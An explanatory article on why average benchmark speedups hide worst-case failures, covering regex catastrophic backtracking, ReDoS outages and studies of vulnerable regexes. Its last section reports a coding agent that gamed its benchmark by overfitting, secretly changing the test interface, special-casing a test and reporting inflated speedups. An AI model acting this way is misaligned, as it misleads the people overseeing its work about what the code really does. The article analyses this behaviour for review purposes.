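# Average benchmark scores and worst-case failures in code written by AI agents

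## What an average speed score measures, and how one input can take exponential time

A program can be faster than its rivals on average and still hang on a few inputs. Developers usually compare speed on a benchmark suite, a fixed set of programs or inputs, and reduce the running times to one number. Dan Luu's essay *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026) describes a text-matching program, FRE, that appeared to be 1.4 times as fast on average as an established rival. On some tests outside the suite, FRE ran for so long that it was not worth waiting for the result.

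FRE is the work of a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Such an agent can rerun a benchmark suite as often as its budget allows and keep any change that raises the score, so what the score leaves out matters a lot.

### Averages, worst cases and tails

Most speed scores start from the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one on the same input. If the old program took three seconds and the new one takes two, the speedup is 1.5. The inverse ratio is the slowdown. A suite of k tests gives k speedups, s₁ to sₖ, and there are three common ways to average them:

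- arithmetic mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k
- geometric mean: (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k), the k-th root of the product
- harmonic mean: k / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₖ)

These can give quite different results on the same data. FRE's score was a geometric mean. Suppose a new program runs 1.5 times as fast as the old one on 99 tests and a thousand times slower on the hundredth. The geometric mean of the speedups is (1.5^99 × 0.001)^(1/100), or about 1.39, so the program is scored as 39% faster. The slow input lowers the score only if it is in the suite and the program finishes running on it, since a run that never ends has no running time to put into the formula.

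Three other terms describe what an average leaves out. The worst case is the longest running time over all inputs of a given size. The typical case is the running time on inputs that usually turn up, and the median is a reasonable estimate of it. The tail is the slowest small share of cases, which people often report as a percentile, such as the 99th, the time within which 99% of runs finish.

A percentile describes the measured runs, while the worst case covers every possible input. There are roughly 3 × 10^42 strings of thirty lower-case letters, and no benchmark suite can include more than a tiny fraction of them. Measurement can show that a bad input exists, but ruling one out requires reasoning about how the program works.

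### How a program matches a pattern

FRE is a regex engine, and regex engines are a clear example of programs that are fast in the typical case but very slow in the worst case. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings (sequences of characters). Web forms use regexes to check that an entry looks like an email address, and editors use them to search text. Davis (2020), in *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service*, gives the regex `.+@.+\..+` for email addresses. It matches some characters, an @ sign, then more characters with a full stop somewhere among them. Davis cites an estimate that 40% of software projects use regexes.

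In a regular expression, an ordinary character matches itself. A `+` after an item means one or more of it, `*` means zero or more, and `?` means zero or one. A vertical bar separates alternatives, and parentheses group items together. `$` stands for the end of the input, `\d` for any digit, and `\s` for any whitespace character, such as a space.

A regex engine is software that checks whether a string matches a regex. This is difficult because a pattern often allows more than one way to continue. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, uses the pattern `abab|abbb` and the string `abbb`. Both alternatives start with `a`, so an engine can't determine from the first letter which one will match. One solution is to try `abab`, fail at the third letter, go back to the beginning and try `abbb`, which succeeds.

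That method is backtracking. At every choice, the engine takes one option and saves the others on a list. When an option fails, the engine returns to the most recent saved choice and continues from there. It reports "no match" only when the list is empty. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) lists Perl, Python, Java and PHP among the languages whose engines backtrack. They use backtracking because it makes extra features easy to support, notably backreferences, which require a later part of the string to repeat what an earlier part matched.

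### The same run of letters, split half a billion ways

In the pattern `(a+)+$`, the inner `a+` matches one or more letters a, the outer `+` repeats that group one or more times, and the `$` requires the input to end there. The outer `+` is unnecessary, since `a+$` describes the same strings, but it can greatly increase the work of matching.

Give a simple backtracking engine the string aaab. Starting from the first letter, it goes through these attempts:

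1. One group takes aaa. The next character is b, so this is not the end of the input.
2. The group shrinks to aa and a second group takes the remaining a. The next character is b again.
3. The engine drops the second group and tests for the end of the input after aa. The next character is a.
4. The first group shrinks to a and a second group takes aa. The next character is b.
5. Three groups take one a each. The next character is b.
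6. The engine drops the third group and tests for the end after the second. The next character is a.
7. It drops the second group too and tests for the end after the first. The next character is a.

Attempts 1, 2, 4 and 5 each use up the whole run of letters, and they are the four ways of cutting aaa into groups: aaa, aa-a, a-aa and a-a-a. A run of n letters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring letters, and each gap either is or is not a boundary between two groups, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to split the run. All of them fail because the b is still there at the end. For n = 30, there are 536,870,912 splits.

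The real total is higher. Counting the attempts that stop short of the b brings it to 2^n − 1. An engine looking for a match anywhere in the string then starts over from the second letter, the third and so on, which roughly doubles the total again. Each extra letter still doubles the work.

A person can see at once that the b rules out every split, but a plain backtracking engine cannot. The developers of V8, Google's JavaScript engine, use the similar pattern `(a*)*b` on the string aaa to show that a backtracking engine cannot rule out a match for the final part under a different division of the letters. It therefore has to try every division. It also keeps no record of having already failed at the same position in both the pattern and the string, so it repeats the failure each time it reaches that point by a different route.

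Davis states the general condition for this. A pattern can be drawn as a diagram of states, with arrows for the characters that lead from one state to the next. If two different paths leave a state and return to it while reading the same piece of text, each repetition of that text doubles the number of paths to explore. In `(a+)+`, there are two paths because the next `a` can either extend the current group or open a new one. The result is usually called catastrophic backtracking, in which an engine retries so many alternatives that its running time grows much faster than the input.

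### Timings from a generated website

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of growth while studying security flaws in web applications written by language models. The search feature of one application, a matrimonial website written by a Grok model, turned visitors' text directly into regexes, so a visitor could choose the pattern as well as the string. The researchers timed a regex locally on a run of a's followed by an exclamation mark. They withheld the pattern for safety reasons, so the last column below gives the number of splits for `(a+)+$` only as a comparison.

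| Letters before the "!" | Time (ms) | Multiple of the previous time | Splits of the run, 2^(n−1) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.07 | | 512 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 3.4 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 6.54 | 27 | 524,288 |
| 25 | 208.26 | 32 | 16,777,216 |
| 30 | 6,655 | 32 | 536,870,912 |

Each of the last two steps adds five letters and multiplies the time by about 32, or 2^5, so the time roughly doubles with each letter. Dividing each of the last three times by the number of splits gives a little over 12 nanoseconds. This confirms the rate of growth but doesn't identify the hidden pattern, since any regex whose work doubles with each letter would give a constant ratio.

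The first step is much smaller, at 3.4. Fixed overhead, such as starting the match, probably hides the doubling while the string is short. Tim Peters (2020) logged a similar pattern in *Strange regex cycle*, a report on Python's bug tracker. Peters ran `(?:[^\s()<>]+)+x`, a small piece of a longer regex that had caused trouble, on strings of one letter, two letters and upwards. (The opening `?:` only affects what the engine remembers about the group.) The first six lengths took between 10 and 16 millionths of a second each, with hardly any trend. As the strings grew, the time to fail approximately doubled with each additional character.

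At the rate in the table, 40 letters would take nearly two hours and 50 letters about 81 days. A 50-character input is not unusual for a search box. Someone who tested the regex with nothing longer than 15 letters would have recorded a quarter of a millisecond and seen no problem.

### Quadratic growth is slower, and harder to notice

The running time of a slow regex can grow exponentially or polynomially. Growth is exponential when each added character multiplies the time by a constant factor, such as two, and polynomial when the time follows a fixed power of the input's length. The most common polynomial kind is quadratic, where an input twice as long takes four times as long.

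*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on slow regexes, compares two small patterns on a run of a's with a b at the end. A backtracking engine needs time proportional to the square of the length for `a*a*`, and time proportional to 2 to the power of the length for `(aa*)*`. The times differ because `a*a*` has only two groups whose end points the engine can move, while `(aa*)*` can have as many groups as there are a's.

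Quadratic time can also arise without ambiguity between groups. In early 2026 Peters posted an example in a discussion among Python developers, *Add "re.prefixmatch()", deprecate "re.match()"*. The regex is `\d+\s+`, one or more digits followed by one or more whitespace characters, and the input is a long string of digits with no whitespace. If the program only checks whether the string matches from its first character, it finishes almost immediately. The engine reads all the digits, finds no whitespace after them, retries with one fewer digit each time, and stops when every attempt has failed.

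When the engine searches for a match anywhere in the string, it fails from the first digit, then starts again from the second, reads all the remaining digits and fails for the same reason, and so on from each later digit. For N digits, the lengths of these scans add up to N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2. The total is 465 for thirty digits, compared with half a billion splits for thirty letters in the earlier example, and about 50 million for ten thousand digits. Peters noted that the delay becomes noticeable only when the string is thousands of digits long, and that he knew of no change to the regex that would make it fast in all cases.

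In another report on Python's bug tracker, a user writing as benspiller (2019) gives timings for a search of this type. The regex was `y.*x`, where the full stop stands for almost any character, and the input was a string consisting only of y's. A string of 100,000 characters took 7 seconds and one of 1,000,000 took 690 seconds. The string ten times as long took about a hundred times as long to search, as expected if time grows with the square of the length, although the measurements in between are uneven.

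Writers disagree about whether to call this catastrophic backtracking. Peters reserves the term for exponential time and says his example doesn't qualify, whereas Bhuiyan and colleagues also apply it to polynomial cases. For someone judging code, the label matters less than the size of the input the program will receive. Thirty characters are enough to expose an exponential regex, but a quadratic one can pass every test made of short strings and then stall on a large log file. Quadratic growth has also caused well-known website outages. For that reason, Kumabe and Uezato (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, accept an engine as safe only if its time grows linearly or nearly so with the length of the string.

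### Following every possibility at once

In 1968, Ken Thompson, who later co-created Unix, published a method that meets this standard for ordinary regexes. Most of the languages that don't use it are newer than the method. An engine of Thompson's type reads the string once, from left to right, and keeps a set of all the states it could be in at each point, rather than pursuing one option and saving the rest.

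For `(a+)+$`, the state diagram reduces to two states: "no letter read yet" and "inside a run of a's". Consider aaab again, starting from the first letter. The set contains only the first state before anything is read, and only the second after the first a. The next a could extend the current group or open a new one, but both possibilities lead to "inside a run of a's", and a set holds each member once. The set therefore still contains one state, however many a's follow. No arrow for b leaves that state, so when the b is read the set becomes empty and the attempt fails. With thirty a's followed by a b, this takes 31 steps.

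The engine saves time by discarding duplicate states. Cox explains that a diagram with n states can have as many as 2^n paths running through it, but that the set can never contain more than n states at one time. The engine records only which states are reachable, because the path taken to a state doesn't affect whether the string matches.

Thompson's method translates a regex of length m into a diagram with at most about m states, each with no more than two outgoing arrows. To process one character, the engine visits each state in the set once and follows its arrows, which takes at most a constant times m steps. Searching a string of n characters therefore takes at most a constant times m × n steps, or O(mn). Some sources, including Davis, give the larger bound of m² × n because they allow for diagrams in which every state has an arrow to every other. Both bounds are linear in the length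 of the string. Kumabe and Uezato add that, under a widely used assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can improve substantially on m × n in general.

The same idea handles `\d+\s+`. The engine can add the starting state to its set again at every character, so that all possible starting points advance together in one pass over the digits. The guarantee covers only a single search, and *finding all regex matches has always been O(n²)* (2026) shows that listing every match in a text can still take quadratic time. The method also doesn't extend to backreferences, because the route matters for them.

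Cox compared the two approaches on patterns made of n optional a's followed by n compulsory ones, with a string of n a's to match. For n = 29, Perl needed more than sixty seconds and Cox's short C implementation of Thompson's method needed about twenty microseconds. For n = 100, he put the times at more than 10^15 years for Perl and less than 200 microseconds for his implementation. The string matches the pattern, so the example shows that successful matches can also be slow. A backtracking engine tries to use each optional a before trying to skip it, and the only combination that works is the last one it tries, in which it skips them all. The search time depends on how many wrong options the engine tries before it finds a match, and in a failed match all the options are wrong.

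A backtracking engine can still do well on a benchmark. V8's developers built an engine of Thompson's type but kept it experimental, because their existing backtracking engine was orders of magnitude faster on most common patterns. Part of that gap comes from the implementations, since the older engine translates patterns into machine code. Still, anyone who compared the two engines by their average speed on common patterns would choose the backtracking engine, even though it can fail to finish.

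### Why ordinary tests look fine

The slow inputs in these examples begin with a long stretch of text that fits the ambiguous part of the pattern, and the character that makes the match fail comes late. If either property is missing, the problem disappears. With `(a+)+$`, thirty a's followed by a b set off the half a billion splits. A string of only thirty a's matches on the first attempt, because the first group takes all the letters and the input ends there. A string of thirty b's fails at each position after a single comparison.

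Developers tend to test a regex with strings that should match, such as a valid email address, and strings that are plainly wrong, such as an empty field. Both usually finish quickly. Davis shows that a backtracking engine needs only linear time when matching the string involves no choices, and Bhuiyan and colleagues judge that, for most regexes and most inputs, both kinds of engine are fast enough not to delay the rest of the program. Random test strings rarely expose the slow case in a pattern like `(a+)+$`, because they almost never contain a long run of the letter `a`.

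Real patterns can be easier to slow down than this toy one. The regex fragment that Peters timed repeats any character except whitespace and a few brackets, so even without an attacker, a long word or web address can serve as the ambiguous stretch if the `x` the pattern expects never appears.

The problem is also easy to miss because the examples people type by hand are short, and even an exponential regex finishes on a short string in less time than it takes to start the test.

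Line coverage, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, also offers little protection. It is the share of lines of code that ran at least once during testing. *Testing Regex Generalizability And Its Implications* (Davis, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier evidence that engineers under-test their regexes, perhaps because they rely on this measure. A regex normally sits on one line, so a single test input gives it 100% coverage even if many paths through the pattern remain untested. In *Regexes are Hard* (2023), a study of how developers work with regexes, respondents complained that they could not come up with a set of test inputs they considered complete. They also worried less about speed than about whether a regex would match the right strings. The study suggests this may be because many of them did not know that a regex could be dangerously slow.

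## What the record of regex denial of service shows

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users. The familiar kind floods the system with traffic, but one small input can keep a program with a bad worst case busy for a long time. When the slow part is a regex, security researchers call the attack regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS. The two best-known regex outages, at Stack Overflow and Cloudflare, happened without an attacker, and the evidence from both suggests that running time grew polynomially rather than exponentially.

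### Attacks on hash tables

*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) described the general form of the attack. Its targets were hash tables, which programs use to look up stored items quickly. A hash table keeps items in numbered buckets, and a hash function computes each item's bucket from the item itself. Adding n items takes time proportional to n if they spread evenly, but time proportional to n² if they all land in one bucket, because the program has to compare each new item with every earlier one. With b buckets, the probability that n random items all share a bucket is (1/b)^(n−1), so this practically never happens by chance.

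An attacker who knows the hash function can cause collisions on purpose. For one version of the programming language Perl, Crosby and Wallach used half an hour of computing to find 46 eight-letter strings that each left the function's internal state at zero. Joining any three of them also leaves the state at zero, so they yield 46³, or about 97,000, strings of 24 letters that all collide. Perl took almost two hours to load strings designed to collide under its own version's hash function, and two seconds to load strings designed for another version's.

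The researchers also attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intrusions, using less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

Other programs were less vulnerable. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 addresses chosen to collide and 10.55 minutes to load random ones, a difference of only 1.7 milliseconds per request. The web server Apache accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, and quadratic time does little harm with so few items. A bad worst case didn't always give an attacker anything useful, and the same doubt comes up in the later dispute about regexes.

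### Cox and the "corner case" objection

Cox's 2007 comparison of regex engines showed a similar gap between typical and worst-case speed. In one test, Perl needed over a minute to match 29 characters. Cox expected readers to object that the test pattern was a corner case. He answered that an engine that is fast on every input is clearly better than one that is usually fast but can take years on some. He added that milder examples occur in practice, such as using `(.*) (.*) (.*) (.*) (.*)` to split a line into five fields.

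The choice is harder if the backtracking engine is much faster on everyday patterns, as V8's developers found theirs to be. But Cox was right that the milder cases matter, since the regexes behind both outages were closer to his five-field example than to his test pattern.

One of Cox's measurements also shows a drawback of the simplest safeguard, a limit on the number of steps. The limit kept PCRE, a widely used backtracking library, from hanging on his test, but starting at 23 characters PCRE reached the limit and wrongly reported that a matching string did not match. *Regular Expression Article #3* (Cox, 2010) announced RE2, an open-source alternative that Cloudflare later considered moving to.

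### Stack Overflow, July 2016

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went down for 34 minutes on 20 July 2016. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) reproduces the technical part of the company's post-mortem. The regex was meant to remove whitespace from both ends of a line:

```
^[\s\u200c]+|[\s\u200c]+$
```

The square brackets match any one of the characters listed inside them, here whitespace or an invisible character with the code 200c. The first alternative matches these characters at the start of the line, and the second matches them at the end. The second alternative caused the trouble, and the post-mortem simplifies it to `\s+$`.

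A user's post contained about 20,000 whitespace characters in a row, followed by a different character. The regex engine started again from each whitespace character and scanned to the end of the run, so the search took quadratic time, as in Peters's example of a long run of digits. That made 20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1 checks, or just over 200 million (the post-mortem's total is 20,000 lower). The company's engineers also described the time as O(n²) and wrote that this was "not classic catastrophic backtracking".

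At a few nanoseconds per check, 200 million checks take about a second. One delay of that length would not take down a large website, but the post was in the list on the home page, so the servers ran the regex every time someone loaded it. According to the post-mortem quoted in Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff*, Stack Overflow's load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, tested whether each server was working by requesting the home page. When the page became too slow, the load balancer took the servers out of use and the whole site became unavailable. The engineers believed that everything except the home page would have stayed up without that test.

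According to *When Regex Goes Wrong*, the team spent ten minutes finding the cause, fourteen writing a fix and ten deploying it. They replaced the regex with a substring function and planned to audit the site's other regexes.

ADTmag's account doesn't explain why testing missed the problem, but a possible reason is that short runs of spaces cause no noticeable delay. A line with 20 spaces in the middle takes 210 checks, and a line with 200 takes about 20,000, which is still too few to notice. To find the problem, a tester would have had to try many thousands of spaces with something after them.

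### Cloudflare, July 2019

Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for many websites. Its web application firewall uses a set of rules to block incoming requests that look like attacks. On 2 July 2019, a new rule used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic across the company's whole network, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the company's account.

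The rule went live at 13:42 and the first alert came three minutes later. The engineers first suspected an attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall. They switched the firewall off worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. At the worst point Cloudflare had lost about 80% of its traffic. The team had deployed the rule in a trial mode that only records what it would have blocked, but the firewall still had to run the regex on every request.

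The full pattern was:

```
(?:(?:\"|'|\]|\}|\\|\d|(?:nan|infinity|true|false|null|undefined|symbol|math)|\`|\-|\+)+[)]*;?((?:\s|-|~|!|{}|\|\||\+)*.*(?:.*=.*)))
```

The important part, `.*(?:.*=.*)`, is near the end, and Graham-Cumming simplifies it to `.*.*=.*`. It matches any characters, then any characters again, then an equals sign, then any characters. The first two parts can divide the text before the equals sign between them in many ways, and a backtracking engine may have to try all of them.

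Graham-Cumming counted the steps needed to match the simplified pattern against x=x, x=xx and longer strings of the same form. The match took 23 steps with one x after the equals sign, 33 with two, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. All four counts equal k² + 7k + 15, where k is the number of x's after the sign, so the growth is quadratic. If the growth had been exponential, with each extra x adding about 40% as the first few do, twenty would have taken around 14,000 steps.

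A failed match takes more steps. The engine took 4,067 steps to fail on twenty x's with no equals sign, because it also tries again from each later starting point. It can then vary three positions, the start of the attempt and the ends of the first two `.*` parts, so the work grows roughly with the cube of the length, which is still polynomial. Graham-Cumming nonetheless calls the backtracking "catastrophic" for a variant of the pattern that ends in a semicolon and takes 5,353 steps to fail on a similar string.

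The post-mortem names no single request that set off the overload. The rule was running on customers' ordinary traffic.

Cloudflare tested the rule with a suite that sent a huge collection of requests through the firewall and checked that it blocked the ones it should block and let the others through. The suite did not check for excessive processor use. Engineers later found from the logs of earlier test runs that the new rule had not made the suite take any longer, so a limit on total running time would not have caught the problem either. Cloudflare promised to add performance profiling for every rule, but profiling can detect a slow rule only if the suite includes a request that makes it slow.

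Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes. One is that Cloudflare released firewall rules to its entire network within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new threats, while other software went first to a location used only by employees and then to a small share of customers. Another, especially relevant to judging optimized code, is that engineers had mistakenly removed the firewall's protection against regexes that used too much processor time. They had done so a few weeks earlier, during a rewrite intended to make the firewall use less processor time. The rewrite may well have reduced average processor use, but it left nothing to limit the worst case.

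### How many regexes in human code are at risk

These outages show what a slow regex can do, but not how many programs contain one. To estimate that, researchers collect regexes from many published software packages and run detectors on them. A detector is a program that looks for ambiguous patterns, slow inputs, or both.

Davis's 2020 dissertation reports that up to 10% of the regexes used in practice are at risk. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, cite a lower figure from a study by Davis and other researchers, who found that about 1% of more than 400,000 regexes from Python packages, or some 4,000, were vulnerable. The share is uncertain partly because there is no agreed definition of a vulnerable regex. Mahassadi and colleagues warn that the definition behind the 1% figure may miss some dangerous patterns.

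A weak regex can also spread, because programmers who need one for a common purpose are more likely to copy it from a public collection than to write their own, and they often don't fully understand what they have copied.

### Reports in the US vulnerability database

The US National Vulnerability Database collects publicly reported security flaws, each with a CVE identifier. Mahassadi and colleagues searched it for ReDoS flaws. As of September 2025, 341 entries carried the database's label for inefficient regexes. Many others described the same problem under a different label or none, so the researchers also searched the descriptions for phrases such as "catastrophic backtracking". Their final set had 490 entries.

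The earliest report of a regex denial of service flaw dates from 2010, and there were fewer than 20 reports a year until 2020, when the number jumped to 103. It has since stayed at around 60 a year. Mahassadi and colleagues conclude that these flaws are becoming more prevalent. They are more prevalent than before 2020, but the paper's figures show no further rise since then. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for the flaws.

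Nearly all the ReDoS entries describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, and 84% require no special access. Their average severity score is 6.88 out of 10, slightly below the 7.11 for all other entries. Their impact scores are low, as expected for attacks that usually make a system slow or unavailable without exposing any data.

Mahassadi and colleagues compared their ReDoS entries with a list of about 5,000 flaws, published from 2019 to 2023, for which there was some evidence of exploitation. Of the 286 ReDoS entries from those years, 277 (97%) were on the list. If this figure is right, ReDoS may be the kind of flaw that attackers are most likely to use.

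There are good reasons to doubt the 97% figure. The list combines the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue with data from three industry sources. The researchers consider the agency's catalogue the most reliable source available, but it contains none of their ReDoS entries, so the 97% rests entirely on the industry data. The other indicators are mixed. ReDoS entries are more likely than others to link to example attack code (47% against 26%), but none links to Metasploit or Exploit-DB, two well-known collections of working attacks. Scores on a standard measure that predicts exploitation did not differ significantly between ReDoS and other flaws. Mahassadi and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that the predictive measures are limited. It could equally mean that the industry sources count something weaker than a successful attack.

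### Regexes written by language models

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied code that ChatGPT had written for real users. They found 82,843 conversations in which the model had produced code in WildChat, a public collection of conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. About three quarters of these used versions of GPT-3.5 and the rest used GPT-4. The researchers extracted 1,203 regexes from the code and ran four detectors on them.

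| | C/C++ | C# | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regexes extracted | 80 | 46 | 226 | 50 | 38 | 753 | 1,203 |
| Flagged by SafeRegex | 40 | 27 | 160 | 16 | 11 | 309 | 568 |
| Flagged by Rescue | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 26 |
| Rescue timed out | 14 | 5 | 37 | 9 | 8 | 290 | 375 |
| Flagged by ReDoSHunter | 10 | 5 | 19 | 11 | 1 | 222 | 268 |
| Flagged by Revealer as polynomial | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
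| Flagged by Revealer as exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Counted as vulnerable | 36 | 27 | 47 | 16 | 11 | 212 | 354 |
| Share counted as vulnerable | 45% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 32% | 28.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |

The totals are the ones Khanmohammadi and colleagues printed. Some are slightly higher than the sums of the figures for the six languages, which come to 1,193 regexes, with 349 counted as vulnerable.

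The headline figure of 29.4% is hard to interpret because the detectors disagree so much. SafeRegex flagged 47% of the regexes and Revealer flagged 1.3%. Rescue, which tries to build an input that makes the regex slow, found one for 26 regexes and timed out on 375, and the researchers treat a timeout as a likely but uncertain vulnerability. SafeRegex alone flagged 160 regexes in Java, but the final count of vulnerable Java regexes is 47, so a flag from one detector was not always enough for a regex to be counted.

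Khanmohammadi and colleagues consider their figure of 29.4% an overcount. A program can safely use an ambiguous regex if no untrusted text reaches it, if the engine is immune to the problem, or if a time limit stops the match. The detectors analyzed only the regexes, so they could not account for these conditions. Comparing the figure with the 1% or 10% for human code also can't show that models write worse regexes, because the studies used different detectors and counting rules.

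The conversations give clearer evidence that the risk rarely came up. Only two of the English-language conversations mentioned ReDoS, and neither did so as part of writing secure code. In one, a user asked how to respond to a warning about a known flaw, and in the other, ReDoS appeared in a list of 100 types of vulnerability. The model never pointed out that a regex, its own or the user's, might be vulnerable to ReDoS. In earlier work by the same group, ReDoS was one of the few problems that ChatGPT failed to recognize even when the researchers asked about it directly.

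These findings all concern models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far behind the ones people now use to write code. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also gave 1,126 of the WildChat prompts to five newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but they checked that code with a general security scanner instead of the four regex detectors, so the results don't update the 29.4% figure.

The matrimonial website that Kordonsky and colleagues tested in 2026 had a different kind of weakness. Visitors supplied the pattern themselves, so it appeared nowhere in the code. Studies that extract regexes from source code and run detectors on them would miss this flaw, so their counts can be too low in this respect even if they are too high in others.

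### Can a flagged regex bring down a real system?

The main objection to these figures comes from Bhuiyan and colleagues, who reviewed 35 papers on ReDoS published between 2015 and 2024 and found that almost none tested whether an attacker could use a vulnerable regex against a real system. Twenty-seven of the papers looked for vulnerabilities in prepared collections of regexes, and only seven tested live web applications.

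A regex denial-of-service attack requires a backtracking engine, a regex that is slow on some inputs, and a way for the attacker to get such an input to that regex. Even then, it works only if nothing else in the system limits the damage. A detector that examines regexes on their own checks only whether they can be slow. Bhuiyan and colleagues add that the engine is often no longer vulnerable, because several mainstream engines now have defences. In their view, many of the attacks that researchers assume are possible are now obsolete.

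Bhuiyan and colleagues report that ReDoS is the fourth most common type of vulnerability in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and that it has led to more than a million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. If the objection is right and most of the flagged regexes could never cause harm, much of that work was unnecessary. Crosby and Wallach's results with Squid support the objection, since a weakness that was serious in theory added less than two milliseconds per request.

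Some evidence points the other way. Mahassadi and colleagues cite a study by Staicu and others that found 339 of 2,846 popular websites (about 12%) to be vulnerable. That comes closer to showing real exposure than a count of regexes in packages, but it isn't a record of sites that went down. Bhuiyan and colleagues also found that four major engines had adopted the new defences, but that these defences do not always reduce the running time to linear.

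The outages at Stack Overflow and Cloudflare are the strongest evidence that a slow regex can take down a large system. They also show that the usual definition of an attack is too narrow for someone concerned with reliability, because nobody was trying to cause harm in either case. The slow input was a badly formatted post with a long run of spaces at Stack Overflow and normal web traffic at Cloudflare.

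But the regex alone did not cause either outage. Stack Overflow's load balancer turned a slow page into a site-wide outage, and Cloudflare had removed its safeguard and released the rule everywhere at once. The outages are also weak evidence of how often this happens. Cloudflare's engineers had handled 476 requests to change firewall rules in the 60 days before its outage, and the company had not had a global outage of any kind for six years.

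A detector's warning about a regex in an agent's code is a reason to look at the code around it. The reviewer needs to know which engine will run the regex, whether outside text can reach it, how long that text can be, and whether anything stops a match that takes too long. The safe length depends on how quickly matching time grows with the input. Capping the input at 1,000 characters would have kept Stack Overflow's regex to about half a million checks, which is harmless. For a regex whose matching time grows exponentially, such as `(a+)+$`, even a 50-character cap would be too high.

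## Auditing a winning score in two agent-written programs

Two audits from 2026 show how a reviewer can check agent-written code that has done well on its tests. One examines FRE, the regex engine whose average speedup of 1.4x did not carry over to tests outside its benchmark suite. The other examines a rewrite of SQLite, a widely used database program. The rewrite passed its tests but took about 20,000 times as long as the original to look up a row.

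### A month of unsupervised work on FRE

Luu wrote about FRE in *The benchmarkpocalypse* in August 2026. He wanted to see what a coding agent would do with a difficult optimization problem and almost no supervision. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest public models at the time, and worked in a loop for a month. Its instructions prohibited overfitting, which means making gains on the benchmark that don't carry over to other inputs, but nothing in the setup enforced this rule.

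The agent compared FRE with the regex crate, a library for the programming language Rust that Luu calls the fastest general-purpose regex engine in existence. It ran both on rebar, a fairly comprehensive benchmark suite by Andrew Gallant. FRE roughly matched the regex crate after a couple of weeks, and after another couple of weeks the agent reported a geometric-mean speedup of 1.4.

A good score on a large suite used to be harder to fake. Luu recalls that the computer maker Sun once found a way to run one program in a standard processor benchmark 12 times as fast, and that skilled engineers spent a lot of time looking for such tricks. Faking a fast regex engine would have required a good understanding of string matching, low-level optimization and compilers, but Luu did it with a few minutes of typing.

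### Testing FRE on a second benchmark

To check for overfitting, Luu needed a holdout, a set of test cases hidden from the agent during optimization and used only to judge the result. The first few regex benchmarks he looked at were already part of rebar. He didn't trust a language model to design a new suite, and he didn't know enough about regex performance to judge one himself. He settled on the benchmarks for ripgrep, a program that searches files for a regex. Gallant maintains those too, but they were too big to include in rebar.

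On these tests, FRE was 10 times slower than the regex crate in the runs that finished. This understates how slow FRE was, because it leaves out the runs that were too slow to wait for.

Luu then told the agent that a holdout existed and that he would judge FRE on it. After more work, FRE was about 2.4 times slower than the regex crate on the holdout. That average also made FRE look better than it was. A coding agent had put together the holdout tests, and some of them made little sense, at least when weighted equally with the rest. On the tests that seemed to matter, FRE was 4 times slower.

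Luu found, as he had before, that mentioning the holdout worked better than telling the agent to write general code or not to cheat. Mentioning it takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The agent had extra working time after the message, and there was no comparison with an agent that had the same extra time but no message. According to Luu's follow-up essay, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, the message also told the agent that it was doing poorly on the holdout. An agent could act on that information even if the prospect of a hidden test had no effect on it. Luu says he hasn't tried enough examples to know whether the trick generalizes.

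If an agent gets feedback from a holdout and keeps revising its code until the holdout score improves, the holdout gradually becomes another benchmark to optimize for. The reviewer then needs new tests to judge the result.

### The agent had changed the benchmark

Before publishing, Luu spent a minute checking the rebar results and found more problems. The agent had instructions to run the tests exactly as Gallant's suite runs them, but it had changed the interface through which the tests call the engine, and the new interface allowed optimizations that the original did not. Once Luu had this fixed, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the regex crate on rebar, but still twice as fast as RE2.

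This correction also changes the estimate of how badly FRE overfitted. With the false score, FRE went from 1.4 times faster on rebar to 2.4 times slower on the holdout, a drop by a factor of about 3.4 (1.4 × 2.4). With the corrected score, FRE was already 1.5 times slower on rebar, so the drop is only a factor of 1.6 (2.4 / 1.5). The changed interface accounts for the rest, a factor of about 2.1. Luu concludes that telling the agent about the holdout worked even better than it first seemed.

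The agent then worked for a few more hours and reported a speedup of 1.28. Luu spent another minute looking for cheating and found several cases. One test counts the matches of `(?s)^(.*)$`. The `(?s)` lets the full stop match line breaks too, and `^` stands for the start of the text, so the pattern always matches the whole text exactly once. FRE returned the count without reading the text. In another test, the engine was supposed to search one line at a time, but FRE searched many lines together. With these and other problems fixed, FRE was 1.4 times slower than the regex crate.

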